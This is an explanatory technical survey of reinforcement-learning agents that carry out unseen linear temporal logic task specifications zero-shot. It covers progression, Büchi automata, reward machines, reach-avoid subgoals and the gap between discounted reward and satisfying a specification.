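# Zero-Shot Execution of Unseen Compositional Task Specifications by Trained Agents

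## What it means to execute an unseen task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Ordinarily the agent learns a single task, defined by the reward, and has to be trained again if the task changes. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the task along with its view of the world. It practises on many descriptions and should then be able to carry out tasks whose descriptions it never met in training. Carrying out such a task with no further training is called zero-shot execution.

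The task description can be an English sentence or a specification, meaning a task written in a formal language. The usual formal language is linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over time that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Automata and reward machines, two kinds of finite-state machine, can also specify tasks. Many researchers have trained each agent to satisfy one fixed LTL formula. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) contrasts that work with the harder aim of a single policy that takes any formula as input and satisfies formulas it has not seen.

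### The agent's world and the words for it

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ below 1, which shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. On a grid, for instance, the state is the position of the agent and every object, and the actions are steps up, down, left and right.

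A policy maps each state to probabilities over actions. For example, when the goal is to the right, the agent might step right with probability 0.9. A reward is a number the agent receives after a step, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurred.

LTL refers to atomic propositions rather than directly to states. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each moment, such as "the agent is in the blue zone". The labelling function L connects the two by mapping each state to the set of propositions true in it. If the agent stands where a blue zone and a green zone overlap, L returns {blue, green}; if the agent is on open floor, L returns the empty set. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), whose *LTL2Action* is an early and much-copied system of this kind, compare the labelling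 function to a collection of event detectors that fire when something of interest happens.

Applying L to every state of a trajectory gives its trace. A robot that crosses open floor, drives through blue and ends in green leaves the trace ∅, {blue}, ∅, {green}. The trace omits everything else about the trajectory, so if no proposition mentions the furniture, a robot that knocked over a lamp leaves the same trace as one that did not.

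### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula φ takes one of these forms, where a is an atomic proposition and ψ is another formula:

φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", X means "next", and U means "until". These are enough to define "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and the two operators used most in practice, "eventually" (F φ, short for true U φ) and "always" (G φ, short for ¬F¬φ).

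The meaning is exact. Let w be an infinite trace, w₀ its first set of propositions, and w[j…] what remains of it from step j on. Then:

- w satisfies a if a is in w₀;
- w satisfies ¬φ if it does not satisfy φ, and φ ∧ ψ if it satisfies both;
- w satisfies X φ if w[1…] satisfies φ;
- w satisfies φ U ψ if there is some step j ≥ 0 at which w[j…] satisfies ψ, and w[i…] satisfies φ at every earlier step i.

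Four formulas cover most of the patterns that matter here.

| Formula | Read aloud | Can a finite run complete it? | Can a finite run break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(a ∧ F b) | Reach a at some point, and reach b then or later | Yes | No |
| ¬a U b | Stay off a until you reach b | Yes | Yes |
| GF a ∧ GF b | Keep coming back to a and keep coming back to b, forever | No | No |
| FG a | From some moment on, stay at a forever | No | No |

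English readings of these formulas can mislead. F(a ∧ F b) allows the agent to visit b before a, but that early visit doesn't count. The formula ¬a U b requires b to happen, so an agent that avoids a forever but never reaches b fails. Once b has happened, the agent may visit a. GF and FG look alike but mean different things. GF a lets the agent leave a as often as it likes, provided it always returns, while FG a requires the agent to eventually stay at a forever.

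In the trace ∅, {a}, ∅, {b}, the proposition a holds at step 1 (counting from 0) and b holds at step 3. The trace therefore satisfies F(a ∧ F b) at step 3, whatever comes next. It violates ¬a U b at step 1, because a becomes true before b does.

The last two columns of the table distinguish finite-horizon from infinite-horizon tasks. An observer can confirm after finitely many steps that an agent has completed a finite-horizon task. No finite run can show whether an agent satisfies GF a ∧ GF b, because the agent might later stop returning to a or b. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) list the main kinds of infinite-horizon task as persistence (reach a condition and keep it, FG a), recurrence (make something true infinitely often, GF a) and response (whenever one event happens, complete some task afterwards, as in G(a → F b)). Safety constraints such as G ¬b ("never touch b") fall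 in between, because a finite run can show that the agent has broken the constraint but not that it will respect it forever.

### The objective and the reward

With these pieces the training problem fits on one line. Let ξ be a probability distribution over formulas, and let π|φ be the policy π when it receives the formula φ. The best policy is

π* = arg max over π of E( 1(τ ⊨ φ) ), with φ drawn from ξ and τ produced by π|φ.

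Here τ ⊨ φ means that the trace of the trajectory τ satisfies φ, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if it does and 0 if not. The expectation is therefore the probability that the agent satisfies a formula drawn at random from ξ. Because the objective is an average over ξ, a formula that ξ could never produce has no weight in it, so a policy can score perfectly however it behaves on that formula.

Training needs a reward for each episode. Vaezipoor and colleagues draw a new formula at the start of every episode and compute the reward from the trace:

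- +1 as soon as the trace so far guarantees that the formula is satisfied;
- −1 as soon as the trace so far guarantees that it is violated;
- 0 in every other case.

The episode ends on either of the non-zero outcomes, or when time runs out. The formula and labelling function determine the reward, so nobody has to write one by hand. But for a formula like GF a, the reward stays at 0 forever and the agent learns nothing. This is one reason Vaezipoor and colleagues' method covers only finite-horizon tasks. The reward also depends on history. Under F(a ∧ F b), reaching b earns +1 if the agent has already been to a, and nothing otherwise. An agent that sees only the current state and the original formula can't tell these cases apart, so something has to keep track of what remains of the task.

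The reward is close to the objective but not identical to it. For example, an agent might have to choose between standing still and attempting a task, where the attempt succeeds 40% of the time and breaks the specification 60% of the time. Under the objective, the attempt is better, because standing still never satisfies the formula. But under the reward, ignoring discounting, the attempt is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is less than the 0 the agent gets for standing still.

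Discounting also means that the behavior with the highest expected return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. With γ = 0.94, the value that Vaezipoor and colleagues use on their grid, a success after 12 steps is worth about 0.48 and a success near the 75-step limit about 0.01. Jackermeier and Abate give a sharper example for tasks that never end, where the agent earns a reward at every visit to certain "accepting" stages of the task. One action always leads to a loop that gives a reward on every second step, while the other leads to a loop that gives one on every step, with a 1% chance of getting stuck for good. Under ordinary discounting, the risky action has the higher expected return for any γ above roughly 0.01, although the safe one satisfies the specification more often. A known remedy, eventual discounting, reduces the reward only at each visit to an accepting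 stage, not at the steps between visits. Jackermeier and Abate still use ordinary discounting for their main experiments, because a robot that takes very long to do its job is not much use. This is a reasonable choice, and it means that their agents learn to trade some reliability for speed.

### LetterWorld and ZoneEnv

Two environments from Vaezipoor and colleagues recur throughout this literature.

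LetterWorld is a 7×7 grid. Twelve letters, each appearing twice, occupy 24 of the 49 squares, and each letter is a proposition that is true when the agent stands on it. The agent sees the whole grid, centred on itself. It moves one square at a time in four directions and has 75 steps to finish. In Jackermeier and Abate's version, an agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. Because every letter appears twice, the agent can usually complete a task in more than one way, and some ways are shorter than others.

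ZoneEnv has continuous motion instead of a grid. A simulated robot steers and accelerates on a walled plane with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours. The colours are the propositions. The robot senses the zones by lidar (distance readings in a ring around it) and has 1,000 steps per episode. Jackermeier and Abate also end the episode, with a penalty, if the robot touches a wall. Both environments randomize the layout in every episode, so memorizing a route doesn't help.

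Vaezipoor and colleagues generate the tasks from small grammars. Their partially ordered tasks combine several sequences of goals, such as "c, then a, then b" and "d, then a", which the agent may interleave freely. Their avoidance tasks add prohibitions that change as the agent reaches each goal. An example is ¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j)), which means the agent must avoid a until it reaches k, then avoid h until it reaches j.

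These are toy worlds. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, call their own coloured-zone environments relatively abstract, even after adding a robot arm. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, keep LetterWorld and ZoneEnv and add an arm and a warehouse with objects to handle. They also warn that results from different papers are hard to compare because the environments, test protocols and low-level code vary. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) describes complex robot manipulation as still challenging for policies that receive their formula only at runtime, because the number of possible task combinations explodes and abstract goals give no continuous signal of progress. Its method learns primitive behaviours from demonstrations and combines them at runtime.

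### Four ways for a task to be new

"Generalizes to unseen tasks" can mean at least four things, and an agent may manage one without the others.

The mildest kind of unseen task is a new formula from the training distribution. Vaezipoor and colleagues' grammar for partially ordered tasks yields more than 5×10³⁹ distinct tasks, and training lasted 20 million steps. Even an agent that started a new task at every step would have seen only a tiny fraction of them. Such an agent would have seen at most about one in fifty of the over 970 million avoidance tasks. Most test formulas are therefore new to the agent, but their lengths and shapes are familiar from training.

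A formula can also be longer than any in training, or built differently. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained on partially ordered tasks of at most four sequences with at most five goals each, then tested with sequences of 15 goals and, separately, with 12 sequences at once. Jackermeier and Abate trained in LetterWorld on chains of at most three steps, then tested on 12 goals in a row and on six steps that each included something to avoid. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) uses test formulas that are longer and also stricter, with more propositions under negation. These specifications are out of distribution, but that depends on the agent's training as well as the formula. Jackermeier and Abate's agent trains on random chains of things to reach and avoid rather than on formulas, so a formula that looks unusual may reduce to a familiar kind of chain.

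New propositions pose a different problem. Agents commonly receive each symbol as a one-hot code, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the symbol. If a symbol was absent from training, the network has learned nothing about its position. Vaezipoor and colleagues tested an alternative in a small experiment, giving each letter a random but fixed code of three numbers that was the same in the formula and on the grid. On avoidance tasks, the agent's mean return was 0.667 with half the letters new and 0.607 with all twelve new, against −0.374 for random moves. This is a good result on an easy case, since the agent only had to match codes between the formula and the grid, not find out what a new word refers to. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats propositions as instances of a general predicate with parameters. "Within one metre of this point" and "within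 two metres of that point" then differ only in their parameter values, and the network can interpolate between them. Guo and colleagues still count adaptation to unseen propositions among the field's underexplored problems.

Finally, the environment may change. A reshuffled grid is a new environment only in a weak sense, since training reshuffles it too. Guo and colleagues make stronger changes, such as replacing the simple robot with a wheeled car or a four-legged robot, replacing lidar with a camera, limiting the field of view, and making the zones move. In one test, they used policies trained for a single robot to control several robots in a shared space, without retraining. In such cases, an agent may need an unfamiliar skill to carry out a familiar formula.

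### Why a formal language

Formulas are easier to produce in large numbers than natural-language instructions, the more obvious way to instruct a robot, and they are more exact. Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that with natural language, somebody has to collect a large set of instructions by hand for every environment and attach a reward function to each. A grammar produces unlimited formulas, and the labelling function turns each into a reward automatically. Guo and colleagues add that an ambiguous instruction is hard to interpret consistently and hard to check. For example, "Go to red and then to green" may or may not forbid a detour through green on the way to red. F(red ∧ F green) allows the detour, and forbidding it requires a different formula.

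Specifying tasks as formulas has considerable drawbacks. Somebody must fix the vocabulary in advance and supply a working detector for every word in it. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume that the detectors make no errors. They name this assumption as an open question, along with whether an agent could learn the labelling function and handle the resulting uncertainty. A formula also places no constraint on anything its author left out, so a robot that knocks over a lamp but reaches green still satisfies F green. Plain LTL returns only true or false, with no credit for completing part of a task or for doing it gracefully. Most people would also rather not write LTL. Jackermeier and Abate cite software that translates many English instructions into formal ones, which helps, but the translator then has to resolve any ambiguity in the English.

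The formula does provide a definite standard for judging the agent. Guo and colleagues sort finite-horizon episodes into successes, violations, and those that ran out of time with the task neither completed nor violated. The rates of these outcomes indicate how often the agent completed the task, but reveal less about what it was doing when it didn't. A robot sent to yellow that runs out of time may have been turning in circles, or it may have driven straight to green and parked there. The latter would be goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

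Success can also mislead, because an agent can satisfy a formula without following it. No finite run can violate a partially ordered task, so an agent that kept visiting all the letters, ignoring the formula, would complete every such task given enough time. Vaezipoor and colleagues included an agent that ignores its instructions among their comparisons to check whether some policy does well whatever the formula. The distinction matters most for tasks the agent did not practice in training. Given an unseen task, an agent may do that task, fail at it, or do a different one well.

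## Keeping track of what remains of a task: progression, automata and reward machines

Under F(a ∧ F b), stepping onto b earns +1 only if the agent has already been to a. A reward that depends on the history in this way is called non-Markovian. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

One remedy is to give the policy a memory by using a recurrent neural network, as Kuo and colleagues did in 2020. The network has to learn from rewards which past events matter for which formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that this approach makes the problem partially observable. Finding an optimal policy for such problems is undecidable in general, while for an ordinary Markov decision process it takes polynomial time.

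The alternative is a monitor, a symbolic component outside the network that reads the set of true propositions after every step and updates a record of what remains of the task. The policy receives this record along with its observation, so it needs no memory of the task. Vaezipoor and colleagues compared a monitor with a recurrent memory, using the same kind of network to read the formula in both agents. On new avoidance tasks from the training distribution, the agent with the monitor averaged a total reward of 0.89 out of a possible 1, and the agent with the recurrent memory averaged 0.32. They trained the memory on only the last four steps at a time, which might have hurt its performance, although they saw no improvement with longer stretches.

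### Progression

The monitor in that experiment works by progression, a rewriting rule that Bacchus and Kabanza developed for planning. It takes a formula and the set ℓ of propositions that are true now, and returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy:

- prog(ℓ, a) = true if a is in ℓ, and false if not;
- prog(ℓ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(ℓ, φ);
- prog(ℓ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(ℓ, φ) ∧ prog(ℓ, ψ);
- prog(ℓ, X φ) = φ;
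- prog(ℓ, φ U ψ) = prog(ℓ, ψ) ∨ (prog(ℓ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The last rule covers the two ways to satisfy "φ until ψ". Either ψ is satisfied starting now, or φ is satisfied starting now and the same "until" formula must be satisfied starting at the next step. Since F φ is short for true U φ, the rule for "eventually" reduces to prog(ℓ, F φ) = prog(ℓ, φ) ∨ F φ. Similarly, the rule for "always" is prog(ℓ, G φ) = prog(ℓ, φ) ∧ G φ.

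Here is F(a ∧ F b) on the trace ∅, {b}, {a}, ∅, {b}.

| Step | True now | Result of the rules | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | (false ∧ F b) ∨ F(a ∧ F b) | F(a ∧ F b) |
| 1 | {b} | (false ∧ true) ∨ F(a ∧ F b) | F(a ∧ F b) |
| 2 | {a} | (true ∧ F b) ∨ F(a ∧ F b) | F b |
| 3 | ∅ | false ∨ F b | F b |
| 4 | {b} | true ∨ F b | true |

The early visit to b at step 1 correctly leaves the formula unchanged. At step 2 the rules return F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b). Any trace that satisfies F(a ∧ F b) also satisfies F b, so the formula is equivalent to F b. The rules alone don't make this simplification, and without it the formula would grow at every step. Vaezipoor and colleagues use Spot, a software library for temporal logic, to simplify the formula each time.

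Bacchus and Kabanza proved that progression is correct for every LTL formula, meaning that a trace w satisfies φ exactly when w[1…] satisfies prog(w₀, φ). But correct tracking doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Whatever the agent does, GF a progresses to a formula equivalent to GF a, so its reward stays at 0.

A less obvious case is F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, "go to a, then to b, and never touch c". After the agent has visited both letters, G ¬c remains, and no finite run can turn it into true. An agent that did everything right would therefore get a reward of 0, the same as one that stood still. The avoidance tasks that Vaezipoor and colleagues train on don't have this problem, because each prohibition is written with "until" and lapses when the agent reaches the goal.

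### Why a policy that sees the progressed formula needs no memory of the task

Vaezipoor and colleagues build progression into the environment and call the result a Taskable MDP. Its states are pairs (s, φ), where s is a state of the original environment and φ is the formula still to satisfy. Each action changes s as usual and replaces φ with its progression. The reward is 1 when φ becomes true, −1 when φ becomes false, and 0 otherwise. The possible values of φ form the progression closure of the task set Φ, which contains every formula in Φ and every formula that progression can produce from them.

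Their main theorem concerns a finite set Φ of formulas. For every starting state and every formula in Φ, an optimal memoryless policy for the Taskable MDP sees only s and the current φ, yet achieves the same expected discounted return as an optimal policy that can use the entire history.

The proof relies on the correctness of progression, which makes the reward in the Taskable MDP equal to the original history-dependent reward at every step. Each policy for one problem therefore has a counterpart for the other that takes the same actions and produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities and returns. Since the Taskable MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process, some memoryless policy for it does at least as well as any policy with memory.

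The theorem is about the best possible policy and doesn't imply that training will find it. It also concerns discounted return, which can differ from the probability of satisfying the formula. It assumes, too, that the agent sees the full state s. A robot with a narrow camera may know exactly which part of its task remains but still need memory to recall where it last saw the green zone.

### Büchi automata and tasks that never end

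For GF a, the monitor has to record something other than a shrinking formula, such as the state of a Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a trace one set of propositions at a time and accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. A single visit doesn't prove that the trace will be accepted, but it is a sign of progress, and an agent can receive reward for each one.

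Work on reinforcement learning mostly uses the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). It consists of:

- a finite set of states with an initial state q₀ and some accepting states;
- a transition function δ, where δ(q, ℓ) is the next state when the automaton is in q and ℓ is the set of true propositions;
- a set of jump transitions, written ε, which change the automaton's state without reading anything from the trace.

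The states fall into an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part contains all the accepting states, and the automaton can enter it only by a jump and can't leave it. Runs on the same trace can therefore differ only in when and where they jump. Sickert and colleagues showed in 2016 how to construct, for every LTL formula, an LDBA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.

An LDBA for (FG a) ∨ F b, "settle at a forever, or reach b once", has five states.

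| State | Meaning | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Undecided | Stays in q₀ whatever is true; may jump to q₁ or q₃ |
| q₁ | Committed to reaching b | Stays until b is true, then moves to q₂ |
| q₂ (accepting) | b reached | Stays forever |
| q₃ (accepting) | Committed to staying at a | Stays while a is true, otherwise moves to q₄ |
| q₄ | Failed | Stays forever |

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* contains a diagram of this shape for the equivalent task F red ∨ FG green. Jackermeier and Abate draw a smaller automaton for (FG a) ∨ F b, in which seeing b leads straight from q₀ to an accepting state. This automaton is more convenient because the agent doesn't have to commit to b in advance, but it departs from their definition, under which only jumps connect the two parts.

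The automaton includes the jump to q₃ because no finite part of a trace is enough to tell that the agent has arrived at a for the last time. Without such a choice, no Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy FG a. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes this choice. As Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) explain in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, an agent that takes the jump in effect judges that it can keep a true from then on.

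The product MDP combines the automaton with the environment. Its states are pairs (s, q), and its actions are the environment's actions plus the jumps available in q. An ordinary action moves s according to the environment's probabilities and q to δ(q, L(s)). A jump changes q and leaves s unchanged. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever q is accepting. A run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Whether it will do so depends only on the current pair and what happens next, so a memoryless policy over pairs is enough. An implementation can update q after each step instead of building the product explicitly.

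For example, a robot with the task above might drive into zone a while the automaton is in q₀. If it jumps to q₃ and stays in the zone, it collects reward at every step. If it leaves the zone for even one step after the jump, the automaton moves to q₄ and the robot can never collect reward again, even if it returns to a and stays there for good. That trace satisfies FG a, and the automaton would accept it on a run with a later jump, but the robot cannot undo its earlier jump. To prevent the most obvious mistakes, Jackermeier and Abate disable a jump if the current propositions would immediately violate the next stage.

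An explicit automaton also lets the algorithm learn more from each step. The algorithm has to learn how the environment behaves, but it already knows the automaton's transition function δ. Voloshin and colleagues therefore compute, for each recorded step, what would have happened if the automaton had been in any of its other states. If the task is to alternate between yellow and red forever, a robot that enters red by chance produces useful data for the stage "yellow done, red next" even if it has never reached yellow. This sped up learning in every environment they tested except a simulated car on a circular track. They trained each policy on one fixed formula, so the experiments don't test unseen tasks.

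### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) observe in *Reward Machines* that algorithms usually treat the reward function as a black box, although somebody had to program it. They propose exposing its structure to the agent as a finite-state machine. As Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) define it in *Skill Machines*, a reward machine has a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, and two functions of the current machine state and the set of true propositions. One function gives the next state, and the other gives a reward of 0 or 1. In the more general definition that *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) restates, each machine state outputs a whole reward function over environment states and actions, so the same action can earn 5 at one stage of a task and −2 at another.

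The machine for F(a ∧ F b) has three states. Each cell shows the next state and the reward.

| State | ∅ | {a} | {b} | {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | u₀, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₂, 1 |
| u₁ | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₂, 1 | u₂, 1 |
| u₂ | end | end | end | end |

These states correspond to the formulas that progression produced earlier, with u₀ for F(a ∧ F b), u₁ for F b and u₂ for true. For finite-horizon tasks, a reward machine is in effect progression worked out in advance for every possible trace. The table also shows that the task is complete at once if a and b are true together, because F b includes the present moment. The formula for "a, and then b at a strictly later step" is F(a ∧ X F b), and in its machine {a, b} leads from u₀ to u₁.

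Reward machines have the expressive power of regular languages, as Toro Icarte and Klassen note, so they can describe sequences, conditionals and loops. They can also describe some tasks that LTL cannot. For instance, a machine that alternates between two states can reward reaching b on an even-numbered step, and no LTL formula over b can express that condition. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite a conversion from certain fragments of LTL to reward machines, including formulas that a finite run can complete, formulas that a finite run can break, and LTL read over finite traces. Their example is "go to a button, then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region". The machine's terminal states end the task, so the ban on blue lasts only as long as the task does, which avoids the problem that G ¬c posed for progression.

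A reward machine has no acceptance condition for infinite runs. It can keep outputting a reward at every visit to a, but collecting a large discounted total isn't the same as satisfying GF a. FG a is even harder to express because the machine has no jumps. LDBAs cover both formulas, along with the rest of LTL and every regular finite-horizon task. None of these machines can count without limit, so "Deliver as many parcels as you picked up", with no cap on the number, would need infinitely many states.

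### From an automaton to reach-avoid subgoals

In single-task training, the agent can learn separate behaviour for each automaton state. This fails for unseen tasks, because a new formula brings a new automaton, whose state q₃ is unrelated to the q₃ of any automaton in training. Jackermeier and Abate instead describe each state by the ways to succeed from it, in terms common to all tasks.

They first run a depth-first search from the current state. It follows transitions until it returns to a state already on the path, and keeps the path if the loop it has just closed contains an accepting state. Each path q₁, q₂, … that survives is one way to satisfy the formula. For each step of the path, they then collect two sets of assignments, where an assignment is a set of propositions that can be true together:

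- Aᵢ⁺, the assignments that advance the path, with δ(qᵢ, ℓ) = qᵢ₊₁;
- Aᵢ⁻, the assignments that leave it, with δ(qᵢ, ℓ) equal to neither qᵢ nor qᵢ₊₁.

The agent must bring about something in Aᵢ⁺ and avoid everything in Aᵢ⁻ until it does. This is a reach-avoid subgoal, and a path yields a sequence of these subgoals.

The task F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c means "visit a and b in either order and never touch c". In a world whose zones don't overlap, the possible assignments are ∅, {a}, {b} and {c}. The automaton for this task needs no jumps.

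| State | ∅ | {a} | {b} | {c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: nothing done | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ | q₄ |
| q₁: a done | q₁ | q₁ | q₃ | q₄ |
| q₂: b done | q₂ | q₃ | q₂ | q₄ |
| q₃: both done (accepting) | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₄ |
| q₄: failed | q₄ | q₄ | q₄ | q₄ |

From q₀, the search goes to q₁ and then to q₃, which loops back to itself. Because q₃ is accepting, the path q₀, q₁, q₃, q₃, … qualifies. The search also tries q₄, but the loop there contains no accepting state, so it discards that branch. Starting over through q₂, it finds q₀, q₂, q₃, q₃, …, and there are no other paths. The first path yields these subgoals:

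1. In q₀: reach {a}, avoid {b} and {c}.
2. In q₁: reach {b}, avoid {c}.
3. In q₃, forever: remain in ∅, {a} or {b}, avoid {c}.

The path through q₂ gives the same list with a and b swapped. For a recurring task such as GF a ∧ GF b, the subgoals are on the loop itself, so the list repeats "reach a, reach b" forever.

Subgoal 1 contains a prohibition that the task doesn't. Touching b before a is harmless under the formula, but it takes the automaton to q₂, which is off the chosen path. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every such departure can be too restrictive for the policy, so they keep an assignment in Aᵢ⁻ only if it would lower the agent's estimated prospects by at least a threshold of 0.4. Touching b leads to a state from which only a remains, so the estimate should hardly drop and the filter should remove the prohibition. Touching c leaves no way to succeed, so that prohibition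 should stay. The extraction is exact, but the filter relies on a learned estimate, and a poor estimate could cause it to remove a prohibition that matters.

If many propositions can be true at once, the sets of assignments become large. Four propositions that combine freely give 16 assignments, and the condition "a and not c" covers four of them: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* replaces each set with the shortest equivalent Boolean formula, which it finds with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm from circuit design. The sections "Solving one subgoal at a time" and "Taking later subgoals into account" explain how policies use such subgoals.

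### What is correct for every formula, seen or unseen

Progression, automaton construction and the collection of Aᵢ⁺ and Aᵢ⁻ involve no training. These procedures work the same way on a formula of 200 symbols as on one of five, whether or not an agent was trained on it. The agent therefore doesn't have to generalize to know which part of an unfamiliar task remains, which removes part of the zero-shot problem.

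The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, because a single false detection of a changes F(a ∧ F b) to F b permanently. The translation software must also be free of bugs, and the simplifier must recognize every formula that is equivalent to true or false, even when the equivalence isn't obvious from its form. The shortened Boolean conditions also require a correct list of the assignments that can occur in the environment. With an LDBA, the record is correct relative to the jumps the agent has taken, and jumping too early can make a run fail even though its trace satisfies the formula.

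No such guarantee covers how the policy uses the record. Jackermeier and Abate tested one LetterWorld formula with 11 propositions whose automaton has 656 states, and their agent satisfied it 98% of the time. Its success rate was comparatively low on the much shorter ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which requires the agent to reach f while avoiding five other letters. The automaton for this formula is tiny, but the task is hard because the agent has to steer through a crowded grid.

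### The cost of large automata

In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows exponentially or faster with the length of the formula. Even the simple task "visit n zones in any order" needs a state for every subset of zones already visited, or 2ⁿ states, and the zones can be visited in n! orders. For n = 12 there are 4,096 states but about 479 million paths, too many for a search that lists each path separately to finish in useful time. Progression avoids this problem by computing only the formulas that the agent reaches. Vaezipoor and colleagues' largest partially ordered tasks combine 12 sequences of three to five goals each. A sequence of five goals has six stages of progress, so such a task allows up to 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations of partial progress, but their monitor handles only one combination at a time.

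The policy still has to interpret that one formula, which can be long. An automaton moves some of this computation from the policy into the search. Progression tends to need less computation for long lists of unordered goals, but tasks that never end require an automaton.

### The gap between discounted reward and satisfaction

Even a perfect monitor does not determine what the agent should maximize. In the earlier example of a safe slow loop and a risky fast one, the risky option had a 99% chance of success. Voloshin and colleagues analyse the general case, in which it succeeds with probability α. The expected discounted return is 1/(1 − γ²) for the safe option and α/(1 − γ) for the risky one, so an agent that maximizes this return takes the risk whenever α > 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, it prefers a 51% chance of the fast loop to certain success on the slow one.

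Their remedy, eventual discounting, multiplies later rewards by γ only when the automaton is in an accepting state, and by 1 at all other steps. A run that visits accepting states n times in total has the return

1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

however long the gaps between visits. A run that satisfies the formula visits them infinitely often and has the return 1/(1 − γ). In the example, the safe action is now worth 1/(1 − γ) and the gamble α/(1 − γ), so the better return goes with the higher probability of success.

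The match isn't perfect in general, because a run that eventually fails can collect some reward first. Let O be the expected number of accepting visits among a policy's failing runs. Multiplying the expected return by 1 − γ gives the probability of satisfaction plus an error, and since 1 − γⁿ is at most n log(1/γ), that error is at most O log(1/γ). Comparing the policy that maximizes the return with the best possible policy involves two such errors, which leads to the bound

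(best satisfaction probability) − (satisfaction probability of the return-maximizing policy) ≤ 2 log(1/γ) · sup O,

where sup O is the largest value of O over all policies.

The strength of this guarantee depends on sup O. If failing runs make at most 10 accepting visits on average, γ = 0.999 keeps the loss below about 2 percentage points. A robot that patrols between two zones, with a 0.1% chance per lap of slipping into a forbidden one, completes about 1,000 laps before failing, so the same guarantee requires γ to be about 0.99999. In a finite environment sup O is finite, so some γ close enough to 1 always exists, though its value may be unknown. With infinitely many policies, sup O can be infinite because of policies that Voloshin and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe", and the bound then guarantees nothing.

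Jackermeier and Abate extend the bound to a distribution over formulas, with O averaged over that distribution. Their experiments use ordinary discounting and do not test eventual discounting. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead assume that the environment is deterministic, which excludes gambles like the one above, so that the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the task.

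### Why no algorithm can guarantee to learn most LTL tasks

The bound for eventual discounting applies to the policy that maximizes the return, but it doesn't limit how much experience an agent needs to find that policy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for most formulas no amount of experience fixed in advance is enough.

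They use the standard criterion of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner meets it if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability η, it produces a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − η. The number of steps it samples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/η and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that a learner can meet this criterion in all environments if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps H always settles whether a trace satisfies it. The formula a ∧ X a is finitary with H = 2. This is much narrower than "finite-horizon" as used so far. Even F a is not finitary, because a run that hasn't reached a after a million steps may still do so.

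The counterexample for "eventually reach h" is a pair of tiny environments. The agent starts in a state g with two actions. One action leads to h with probability p, the other leads with probability p to a dead end, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has seen itself leave g, it can only guess, and in at least one of the two environments it will guess wrong at least half the time. After N tries, the chance that it has seen nothing is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping the failure probability below η therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ η, or

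N ≥ log(2η)/log(1 − p).

For η = 0.1 this means at least 161 tries if p is 0.01, and about 16,100 if p is 0.0001. The environment has the same number of states and actions in both cases, so no bound that depends only on those numbers can hold for every p. Yang and colleagues show that the same construction works for every non-finitary formula if the states are labelled suitably. They also ran existing algorithms on such examples and found that the number of samples needed for reliable learning rose steeply as p fell.

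The argument does not apply to discounted objectives, because they give little weight to the distant future. If p is tiny, the agent will probably reach h so late that success is worth almost nothing, so a wrong guess barely reduces the discounted value. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such relaxed objectives are learnable for any fixed discount, but a policy nearly optimal for one of them may be far from optimal for the formula. Other ways to avoid the problem are to know the smallest transition probability in advance, or to accept a learner that reports whatever tolerance it has achieved, which may be no better than ε = 1.

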